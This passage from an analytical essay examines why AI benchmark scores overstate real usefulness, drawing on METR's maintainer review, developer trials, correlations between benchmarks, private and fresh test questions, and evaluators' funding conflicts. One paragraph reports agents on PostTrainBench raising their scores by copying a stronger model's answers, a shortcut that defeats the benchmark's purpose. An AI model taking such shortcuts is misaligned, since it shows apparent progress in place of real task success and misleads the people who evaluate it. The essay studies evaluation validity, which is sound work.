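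The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had already accepted all of these, but the maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for such disagreements. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. The average model passed the tests on about 57% of tasks, and maintainers would have accepted its patch on about 22%, or 32% after the adjustment.

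The adjustment depends on a small sample of human patches. If the true acceptance rate for human patches were one standard error (about 7 points) higher, the gap would be about 28 points; if it were one standard error lower, the gap would be about 21. The finding that many passing patches were unacceptable is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the gap.

The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, which means the tests were too lax. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of this kind can't detect.

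Test scores also exaggerated the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 and understated the improvement from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, compared with 51 for 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have accepted few more of its patches. Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Opus 4, but its code was better. GPT-5 passed 61 tasks, about as many as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, although its code quality was substantially worse.

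If selection by benchmark score caused much of the gap, the gap should grow as developers keep working towards the benchmark. METR found some sign of this. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. But the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that led the field at release. The trend is too uncertain to support a conclusion about selection.

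The comparison also can't detect contamination. A model that has memorised the original fix will pass the tests, and a maintainer will probably accept the patch too, so memorisation raises both rates. On new problems, the share of acceptable patches could fall further below the published score. But each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

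### Whether developers save time

Benchmark scores don't measure how much time a model saves, because people have to check its work and redo what it gets wrong. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes, and trying a model first and checking its answer takes 20 minutes. If a failed attempt saves nothing, a model that succeeds 57% of the time cuts the average to 46 minutes, while one that succeeds 22% of the time raises it to 67. A company that mistakes the share of patches that pass tests for the share that maintainers accept could therefore expect to save time but lose it.

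In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks on their own projects when they were allowed to use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use it. The best models at the time could complete 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems without help.

A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers returning from the first trial (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Neither estimate is clearly different from zero.

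METR considers these estimates unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers more selective. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

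Earlier trials in companies were more favourable. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three experiments with 4,867 developers, some of whom got access to an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 points, and less experienced developers gained more. METR studied experienced developers working on their own projects, which may explain much of the difference. A benchmark score could not have predicted both results, because the test includes neither the user nor the project.

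### From writing code to releasing software

Finished software depends on more than writing code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public activity and Microsoft's data on AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. This is weaker than a randomised trial, because people may adopt a tool when they are about to start a big project. But they found no difference in trends before adoption, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check.

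Developers who used every generation of coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, recorded 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. In the four app marketplaces studied, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to stages of the work that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a shortage of the other. If code X and human effort H carry equal weight, the output of one stage is

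(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

When X and H are both 1, output is 1. If AI raises X, the supply of code, to 2.8 while H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. The calculation assumes equal weights, but it shows that a model with perfectly accurate benchmark scores could still add little to the amount of finished software.

None of these studies isolates the effect of selecting models by benchmark score, because none compares a model that a developer selected that way with a similar model chosen another way. METR's merge study compares two ways of judging the same patches, while the trials and the GitHub study compare work with and without AI.

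### Scores that rise together

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 across categories. These correlations would be low if developers gained points mainly by fitting models to particular benchmarks.

Because of this agreement, a single number can summarise a model. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one such number. For each benchmark, a curve converts a model's index value into an expected score, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the expected scores match the actual ones very well.

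Researchers have also measured how much of the variation between models one factor can explain. A common method is to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation. If K benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, that sum's share of the variation is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. Five benchmarks with correlations of 0.88 would give about 90%, the figure Krakauer (2026) found for 19 models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for a larger sample.

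| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all models with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

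Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models became more specialised once some developers concentrated on reasoning. That may be true, but four models are far too few to show it, because four models with unrelated scores on four benchmarks would typically give a figure of around 60%. Krakauer also warns that the small samples make the conclusions provisional.

The size of the shared factor is good evidence that benchmarks measure much more than preparation for themselves, but it doesn't show that the factor is a single underlying ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the factor is often just a stand-in for model size. Release dates also inflate the correlations, because later models do better than early ones on everything. Krakauer adds that laboratories optimise for known benchmarks, which has no equivalent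 in human intelligence testing. Practice with multiple-choice questions would also raise many scores together, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such practice could explain much of newer models' lead.

According to Epoch AI, models may have one deep ability that helps with every task, or many unrelated abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch found slight evidence for separate abilities in a weaker pattern in the scores, where Anthropic's models stood out by doing relatively well on tasks requiring actions on a computer and worse on vision and advanced mathematics. If each ability needs separate work, a high average score is weaker evidence of ability on tasks that no developer has worked on.

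A larger sample of open models also shows benchmark-specific differences. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and tried to predict which questions each would answer correctly. With one general factor, the predictions had a 0.90 chance of ranking a correctly answered question above an incorrectly answered one. Adding a factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. Part of the improvement may reflect real skills, since a model can be unusually good at mathematics without having prepared for a particular mathematics test.

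Hardy and colleagues also found that model size accounted for about 40% of the variance in scores. The model's submitter accounted for about 9% of the variance relevant to rankings, more than its architecture did. That 9% could include efforts to game the leaderboard, but it also covers differences in training and documentation. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) similarly finds one general factor across benchmarks, which leaves some relationships between them unexplained, including a negative one between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

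General capability can explain most of the difference in benchmark scores across all models but little of the difference among the candidates for a single release. For example, if general capability contributes a variance of 9 to scores across all models and everything else contributes 3, capability explains 75% of the variance. A developer's final candidates may have only a third of the standard deviation in capability, which reduces its variance to 1. If the other variance stays at 3, capability explains only 25% of the variance among them. Benchmarks can therefore be useful for separating generations of models but poor for choosing the best of 20 checkpoints.

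Correlations also can't reveal an overstatement that affects every model equally. If every score were 24 points too high, the correlations between benchmarks would stay the same. The evidence for a general factor supports using scores to compare very different models, but it doesn't show what share of real tasks any of them can complete.

### What can be put into numbers

Evaluators can measure several parts of the gap for a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified. Sampling noise is the easiest to measure, and a score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. Experts can count broken tests, and evaluators can block access to solutions and see how far the score falls. METR's figure of 24 points is a reasonable estimate of the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers, for models up to late 2025 that are given a single attempt.

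These figures can't be added to give a total. They come from different models and benchmarks, and some measure overstatement while others measure understatement. They can also overlap. For example, a model might look up the original fix to pass an unfairly strict test that would have rejected its own correct patch. Correcting only for the cheating would then make the score a less accurate measure of ability.

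No one has measured how selecting models by benchmark score affects their performance on real work, and doing so would take a large experiment. A developer could choose one candidate by benchmark score and another at random, then have maintainers judge both models' patches for problems that arose after training. The difference between the top scorer's lead on the benchmark and its lead in accepted patches would show how much of the score advantage failed to carry over. If maintainers accepted about 30% of the patches, the experiment would need about 3,700 patches from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in acceptance rate, or fewer if both models attempted the same tasks. By comparison, METR's maintainers reviewed a total of 296 model-written patches.

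## Ways to keep a score informative

Each safeguard limits a different way a benchmark can influence a model. Hiding the questions, for example, stops a developer from training on them but does little to stop the developer from testing 50 candidate models and releasing the highest-scoring one.

### Private questions

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, combines several benchmarks into a single score called the Intelligence Index. In September 2026, it doubled the weight of private tests to 40% to make the index harder to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On 27 October, it announced version 5, the first in which private datasets carry most of the weight (60%, according to its methodology).

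The private tests differ in what they hide. AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, uses 657 tasks held back from a public benchmark. CritPt, a test of physics reasoning, keeps its solutions secret, and an official server marks each attempt. Hiding only the answers protects a test less, because a developer who can read the questions can pay experts to solve them.

IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) argues that version 5 squeezed out points that developers had gained by optimising for public questions. Under version 4.3, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. Under version 5, the gap was 12 points, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 46. (Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, had promised to release the model's weights but had not yet done so.)

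The change of tests probably explains more of this than secrecy does. Kimi did especially badly on HLE-Diamond, a public set of 1,000 difficult questions, where it scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for 3.1 points of the gap. Kimi also scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific command-line tasks that appears to be public, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra had the top score there, so Opus 5.5 can't have led Kimi by more than 29 points. With a weight of 15%, the test accounts for at most 4.4 points of the gap. Together, the two tests could explain up to 7.5 of the 12 points.

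FrontierCode 2.0, the only private test that version 5 added, also has a weight of 15%. For it alone to widen the gap by 9 points, Opus 5.5 would have had to beat Kimi on it by 60 points, assuming that the tests it replaced had shown no gap. Kimi scored 25.5%, so Opus 5.5 would have needed about 85%, which seems unlikely given that Gemini 4 Argon, another leading closed model, scored 25.7%.

Earlier changes to the index support the same conclusion. In July, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 at 60, GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Kimi K3 at 57. By version 4.3 in September, the private share of the index had risen from 20% to 45%, harder tests had replaced several old ones, and the same models scored 50, 47 and 44. Kimi K3, the open-weight model, lost the most, but only 1 point more than Sol and 3 more than Fable. Unless all three companies had gained about equally from public questions, harder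 tests must explain most of the fall.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of secrecy. A cleaner check would randomly split one benchmark into public and private tasks, as Kaggle does with its test sets, and give both to the same models. If a model's lead on the public tasks disappeared on the private ones, a difference in difficulty couldn't be the reason.

Keeping questions private also doesn't prevent selection, because a developer can choose between models by their scores without seeing the questions. Suppose a developer sends ten candidates to a private test, builds ten variants of the winner, and continues like this for five rounds. With the variances used earlier (1 for capability, 1 for benchmark-specific skill and 2 for noise), the last winner would score 9 to 15 points above the original average, depending on how much of its parent's luck with those questions each variant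 inherits. Capability would have risen by less than 4 points.

The questions can also leak during the test. Artificial Analysis sends them to models through the providers' interfaces, so a private question sent to a closed model usually passes through servers that the model's developer controls. The question then stays secret only if the developer doesn't keep a copy.

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't look for mistakes. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set because it could read them. Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing the items and publishing the procedure have opposite effects on a benchmark's validity, and they recommend hiding the items but explaining how the test works. Artificial Analysis roughly follows this approach with AA-Briefcase, a private test built from long workplace projects. It discloses that models from Anthropic, OpenAI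 and Google grade the test, and that it uses three judges to reduce favouritism towards related models. But readers can't check any of the judges' decisions on the private tasks.

### Fresh questions

Even a perfectly secret question eventually becomes too easy. In Esposito and Zhang's theoretical model, an item's power to separate leading models is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is the item's difficulty and c is the capability of the leading models. The exposure z, between 0 and 1, is how far the item has leaked or developers have optimised for it. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches capability. Secrecy keeps z low, but it can't stop c from rising. Once every leading model can answer a question, φ is close to zero and the evaluator needs a new question.

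Fresh questions also protect against contamination if they appear after a model's training data ends. A model can recall older problems, as Qwen2.5 did with contests held before its release. MathArena, a mathematics benchmark, makes the timing easy to check by putting dates in the names of its question sets. For example, Doroshenko lists scores for "ArXiv Math Jan 2026" and "Usamo 2026".

A model may score lower on new questions only because they are harder. An evaluator can estimate the difference in difficulty with a model whose training data predates both sets of questions. Suppose one set dates from March and another from September, and a model with training data up to January scores 62% on the first and 55% on the second. The September set is about 7 points harder for that model. If a model with training data up to June drops from 78% to 61%, about 10 of the 17 lost points may come from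 exposure to the March questions. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores equally.

The estimate needs many questions. With 100 in each set and independent errors, its standard error is about 9 points, so the 10-point difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each set, the standard error would be about 3 points. Writing 1,000 good questions every few months is expensive, and Esposito and Zhang expect each useful question to cost more as models improve, because fewer experts can write one that is hard enough.

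Frequent replacement also makes scores difficult to compare over time. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis had dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three tests that companies often cited in their marketing. By October, it had replaced or upgraded the rest, so none of the nine tests in version 5 had been in the January version in the same form. A model's fall from 57 to 44 therefore doesn't mean it lost ability. According to IT之家, Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index with version 5, which places the main language models since November 2022 on one continuous scale.

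Developers can also practise for a question type even when the questions are fresh. If every new set has the same format and topics, they can use previous sets to prepare for the next one.

### Limits on feedback

An evaluator can limit how many candidates a developer may test. The best of three candidates scores on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, less than half the margin for the best of 20. But a limit of three a month still allows 12 rounds a year, each building on the last winner, so the limit has to cover a long period. It also has to apply to the whole company, because a developer could otherwise open more accounts.

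The best evidence that submission limits can work is the lack of overfitting in most Kaggle contests. But Kaggle's private final scores also discourage overfitting, so the results don't show how much the limits contribute.

Evaluators can also reveal less by rounding scores, but this removes only part of the advantage a developer gains by selecting the top scorer. Suppose the scores of 20 candidates have a standard deviation of 2 points. With exact scores, the winner would be 3.7 points above the average. If the evaluator rounds each score to the nearest 5, several candidates will often tie for first place, and the developer has to choose among them at random. The chosen candidate's exact score would still be 2.0 to 3.1 points above the average, depending on how close the average is to a rounding boundary. Rounding thus removes between a sixth and almost half of the advantage, and it also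 hides real improvements of 1 or 2 points from honest developers. The Ladder, which reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, is better suited to long searches.

Publishing the score of every tested variant would help readers interpret the result, though it wouldn't prevent developers from selecting the best one. If a platform published the scores of all 27 variants in a private test, a reader could see how far the winner was ahead of the others and estimate how much of its lead was luck. This would also reveal developers' unreleased models to competitors, which may be why Arena has not done it, although Cohere Labs requested it.

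Like the Ladder, all these limits work only if the evaluator controls access to the answers.

### Rules inside a developer

Most selection happens inside the developer, where outsiders can't limit it. But the developer can choose candidates on one set of questions and report results on another, which can take little effort. *PragReST*, for example, set aside 57 examples generated by its own model for validation. A set that small catches only large problems, since its standard error at 80% accuracy is 5.3 points. Questions generated by the model being trained may also miss the same weaknesses that the model does.

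*Agaram 2.5B* reports results from both kinds of test. On one set of 25 prompts, the model chose the expected tool every time and gave exactly the right inputs on 16. The team disclosed that it had used this set to choose a checkpoint and that the same tool definitions appeared in the training data, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the model will do with new tools. For the main comparison, the team kept 100 human-written prompts sealed and chose the finalist before it had answered any of them. A language-model judge preferred the finalist to the team's earlier preview model by a net 30 percentage points (95% interval 14.5 to 45). This is better evidence of improvement, although it depends on the judge and provides little information about how the model compares with other companies' models.

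The Agaram team also wrote selection rules before seeing results. While planning its first model, it considered mixing the standard Transformer design with Mamba, whose computation grows more slowly as texts get longer. Under the team's rule, a mixed design had to be more efficient on long texts and do at least as well as the Transformer on held-out Tamil text. In trials with three seeds each, one mixed design matched the Transformer after 25,000 training steps but was clearly worse after 75,000, with an error of 7.28 against 7.00. A team free to stop when it liked the result could have stopped at 25,000 steps and chosen the mixed design.

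A preset rule can also leave a developer with nothing to release. One attempt to repair Agaram's preview model produced no checkpoint that met its acceptance criterion, and the released model came from a different run. No checkpoint in that run met the release rule either, so the team waived one failed identity item, as described earlier. This was a small departure, and the team disclosed it, so readers can judge whether the item matters to them. But waiving a condition after seeing the scores lets developers choose which checkpoint passes, which the rule was meant to prevent. With five conditions, there are five ways to waive one, and each may favour a different checkpoint. A better rule would state in advance what happens if no checkpoint passes.

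The clearer benefit of strict rules is that readers know how a developer made its choice. There is less evidence that such rules produce better models. Hu and Tang's two cautious acceptance rules did no better than keeping whatever scored higher.

A developer can also publish how many candidates it tried. Suppose every checkpoint has a true accuracy of 70% on a 500-question test, with errors correlated at 0.75. The best score will be about 1.6 points too high if the developer tried 10 checkpoints, and 2.6 if it tried 100. Because the difference is only a point, even a rough count would be useful. Providing one takes almost no effort, but outsiders can't verify it, and developers may disagree about whether to include abandoned runs and quick experiments.

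### Attacking a benchmark before release

Benchmark designers can find some weaknesses before developers do. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 advises designers to optimise against their own test before releasing it, because a benchmark ends up measuring the simplest way to raise its score. A designer could, for instance, train a small model on similar questions or ask a coding agent to look for exploits, then check whether any gain in score came from the intended skill.

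One such experiment trained a simple classifier to answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. On MMMU Pro, which is meant to test understanding of images, at least half of the questions could be answered correctly without the image. Designers tend to add the wrong options artificially, so the correct one often stands out. This shortcut works without a leak, so keeping the questions private wouldn't remove it. GPQA's designers used a similar attack to find and remove problematic questions before release.

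Working out the easiest way to get a high score can reveal a flaw in a benchmark. PostTrainBench gives an AI agent ten hours and one H100 chip to improve a small language model, and is meant to measure progress towards AI that can improve itself. shash42 expected the easiest strategy to be finding worked answers from a stronger model and training the small one to imitate them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, the two best agents on the benchmark at the time, did this in most runs. The strongest model can't improve by copying from a stronger one, so a high score is weak evidence of progress towards self-improving AI.

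Many designers try to make scores as low as possible at launch, often by removing every question that a current model gets right. This can create the appearance of rapid progress. Suppose a model can never solve 20% of the questions and has a seven-in-eight chance on each of the others, so it scores 70%. The designer keeps only the 30% it got wrong. A third of those are questions the model usually gets right but happened to miss, so when it retakes them, its score will rise from zero to about 29% even though the model hasn't improved.

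Stress-testing takes some computing and expert time, and it can't find every shortcut. It also uses today's methods, while a popular benchmark must withstand years of attempts with better ones. A designer therefore has to repeat the test when stronger models appear, and be willing to withdraw the benchmark if those models can exploit a shortcut.

### Choosing what to measure

Even a private, fresh and well-tested benchmark can measure the wrong thing. Lambert writes, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." By "easy" he means that developers know how to do it, since he adds that raising scores is expensive. Once a team has a target, it can buy more computing power, write similar training tasks and compare variants until the score rises. None of these steps can show whether a model with a higher score will be more useful.

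Developers spent years raising the share of software patches that passed tests before METR found that project maintainers would reject many of the patches that passed. FrontierCode tries to improve on this by measuring whether a maintainer would accept a change. It combines tests with a list of review criteria, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. But a language model applies the review criteria, so the score's accuracy depends on how well that model's judgments match those of real maintainers. Developers who optimise for the score may learn to satisfy the judging model instead of maintainers.

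Private companies also have too little incentive to find better targets. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a company captures only a fraction α of the public benefit from a more valid benchmark, so it stops investing when another dollar would still bring 1/α dollars of benefit. If α is a quarter, it turns down improvements worth almost four times their cost. Esposito and Zhang recommend public or partly public funding and independent governance. The argument is theoretical, and a public body could also choose poor targets, but it explains why evaluators look for other income.

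### Who pays the evaluator

Arena, which presents itself as a neutral third party, gets much of its income from the companies it ranks. It sells detailed analysis of users' votes to AI developers and other businesses. Its annualised revenue rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million in June, according to company figures reported by IT之家.

One way to keep a score informative is to give developers less feedback, but Arena earns money by giving them more, so it has a conflict of interest even if its rankings are fair. A developer can buy a breakdown of where its model loses votes and use it to decide what to change before the next release. Some of those changes will make the model more useful, but others will only make it more appealing to Arena's voters.

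Other evaluators have similar customers. Artificial Analysis (2025) advertised subscriptions for AI laboratories and businesses from $3,000 a quarter, along with benchmarking support. It promises in its methodology to test all models under identical conditions. Revelo, which publishes coding leaderboards, also offers laboratories evaluations of unreleased models and training data for code generation. Neither arrangement is evidence of biased scores, but a company that supplies both training data and tests has to keep them separate, and outsiders can't easily check that it does.

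The best-known dispute concerns Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. OpenAI's o3 model scored 25.3% on it when no other model had reached 2%. Readers learned later that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, commissioned 300 problems and had access to all the questions and answers except a holdout set. This access doesn't prove that OpenAI used the problems to improve o3, although ZDNet Korea calls the arrangement clear cheating. The late disclosure was still a serious fault, because readers had interpreted the score without knowing who had paid for the test.

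Epoch AI admitted in January 2025 that it should have been more transparent about its partnership with OpenAI. It said it had been unable to disclose the partnership until around o3's launch, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI could still have compared checkpoints on the problems and kept the best one without breaking that agreement, though there is no public evidence that it did.

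The holdout set is better protection because it allows a comparison between problems OpenAI had seen and problems it hadn't. But it has to be large enough. If it contained 50 problems and a model solved a quarter of them, the model's score would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the gap between the two sets would have to be at least about 13 points to be clear evidence that access had helped.
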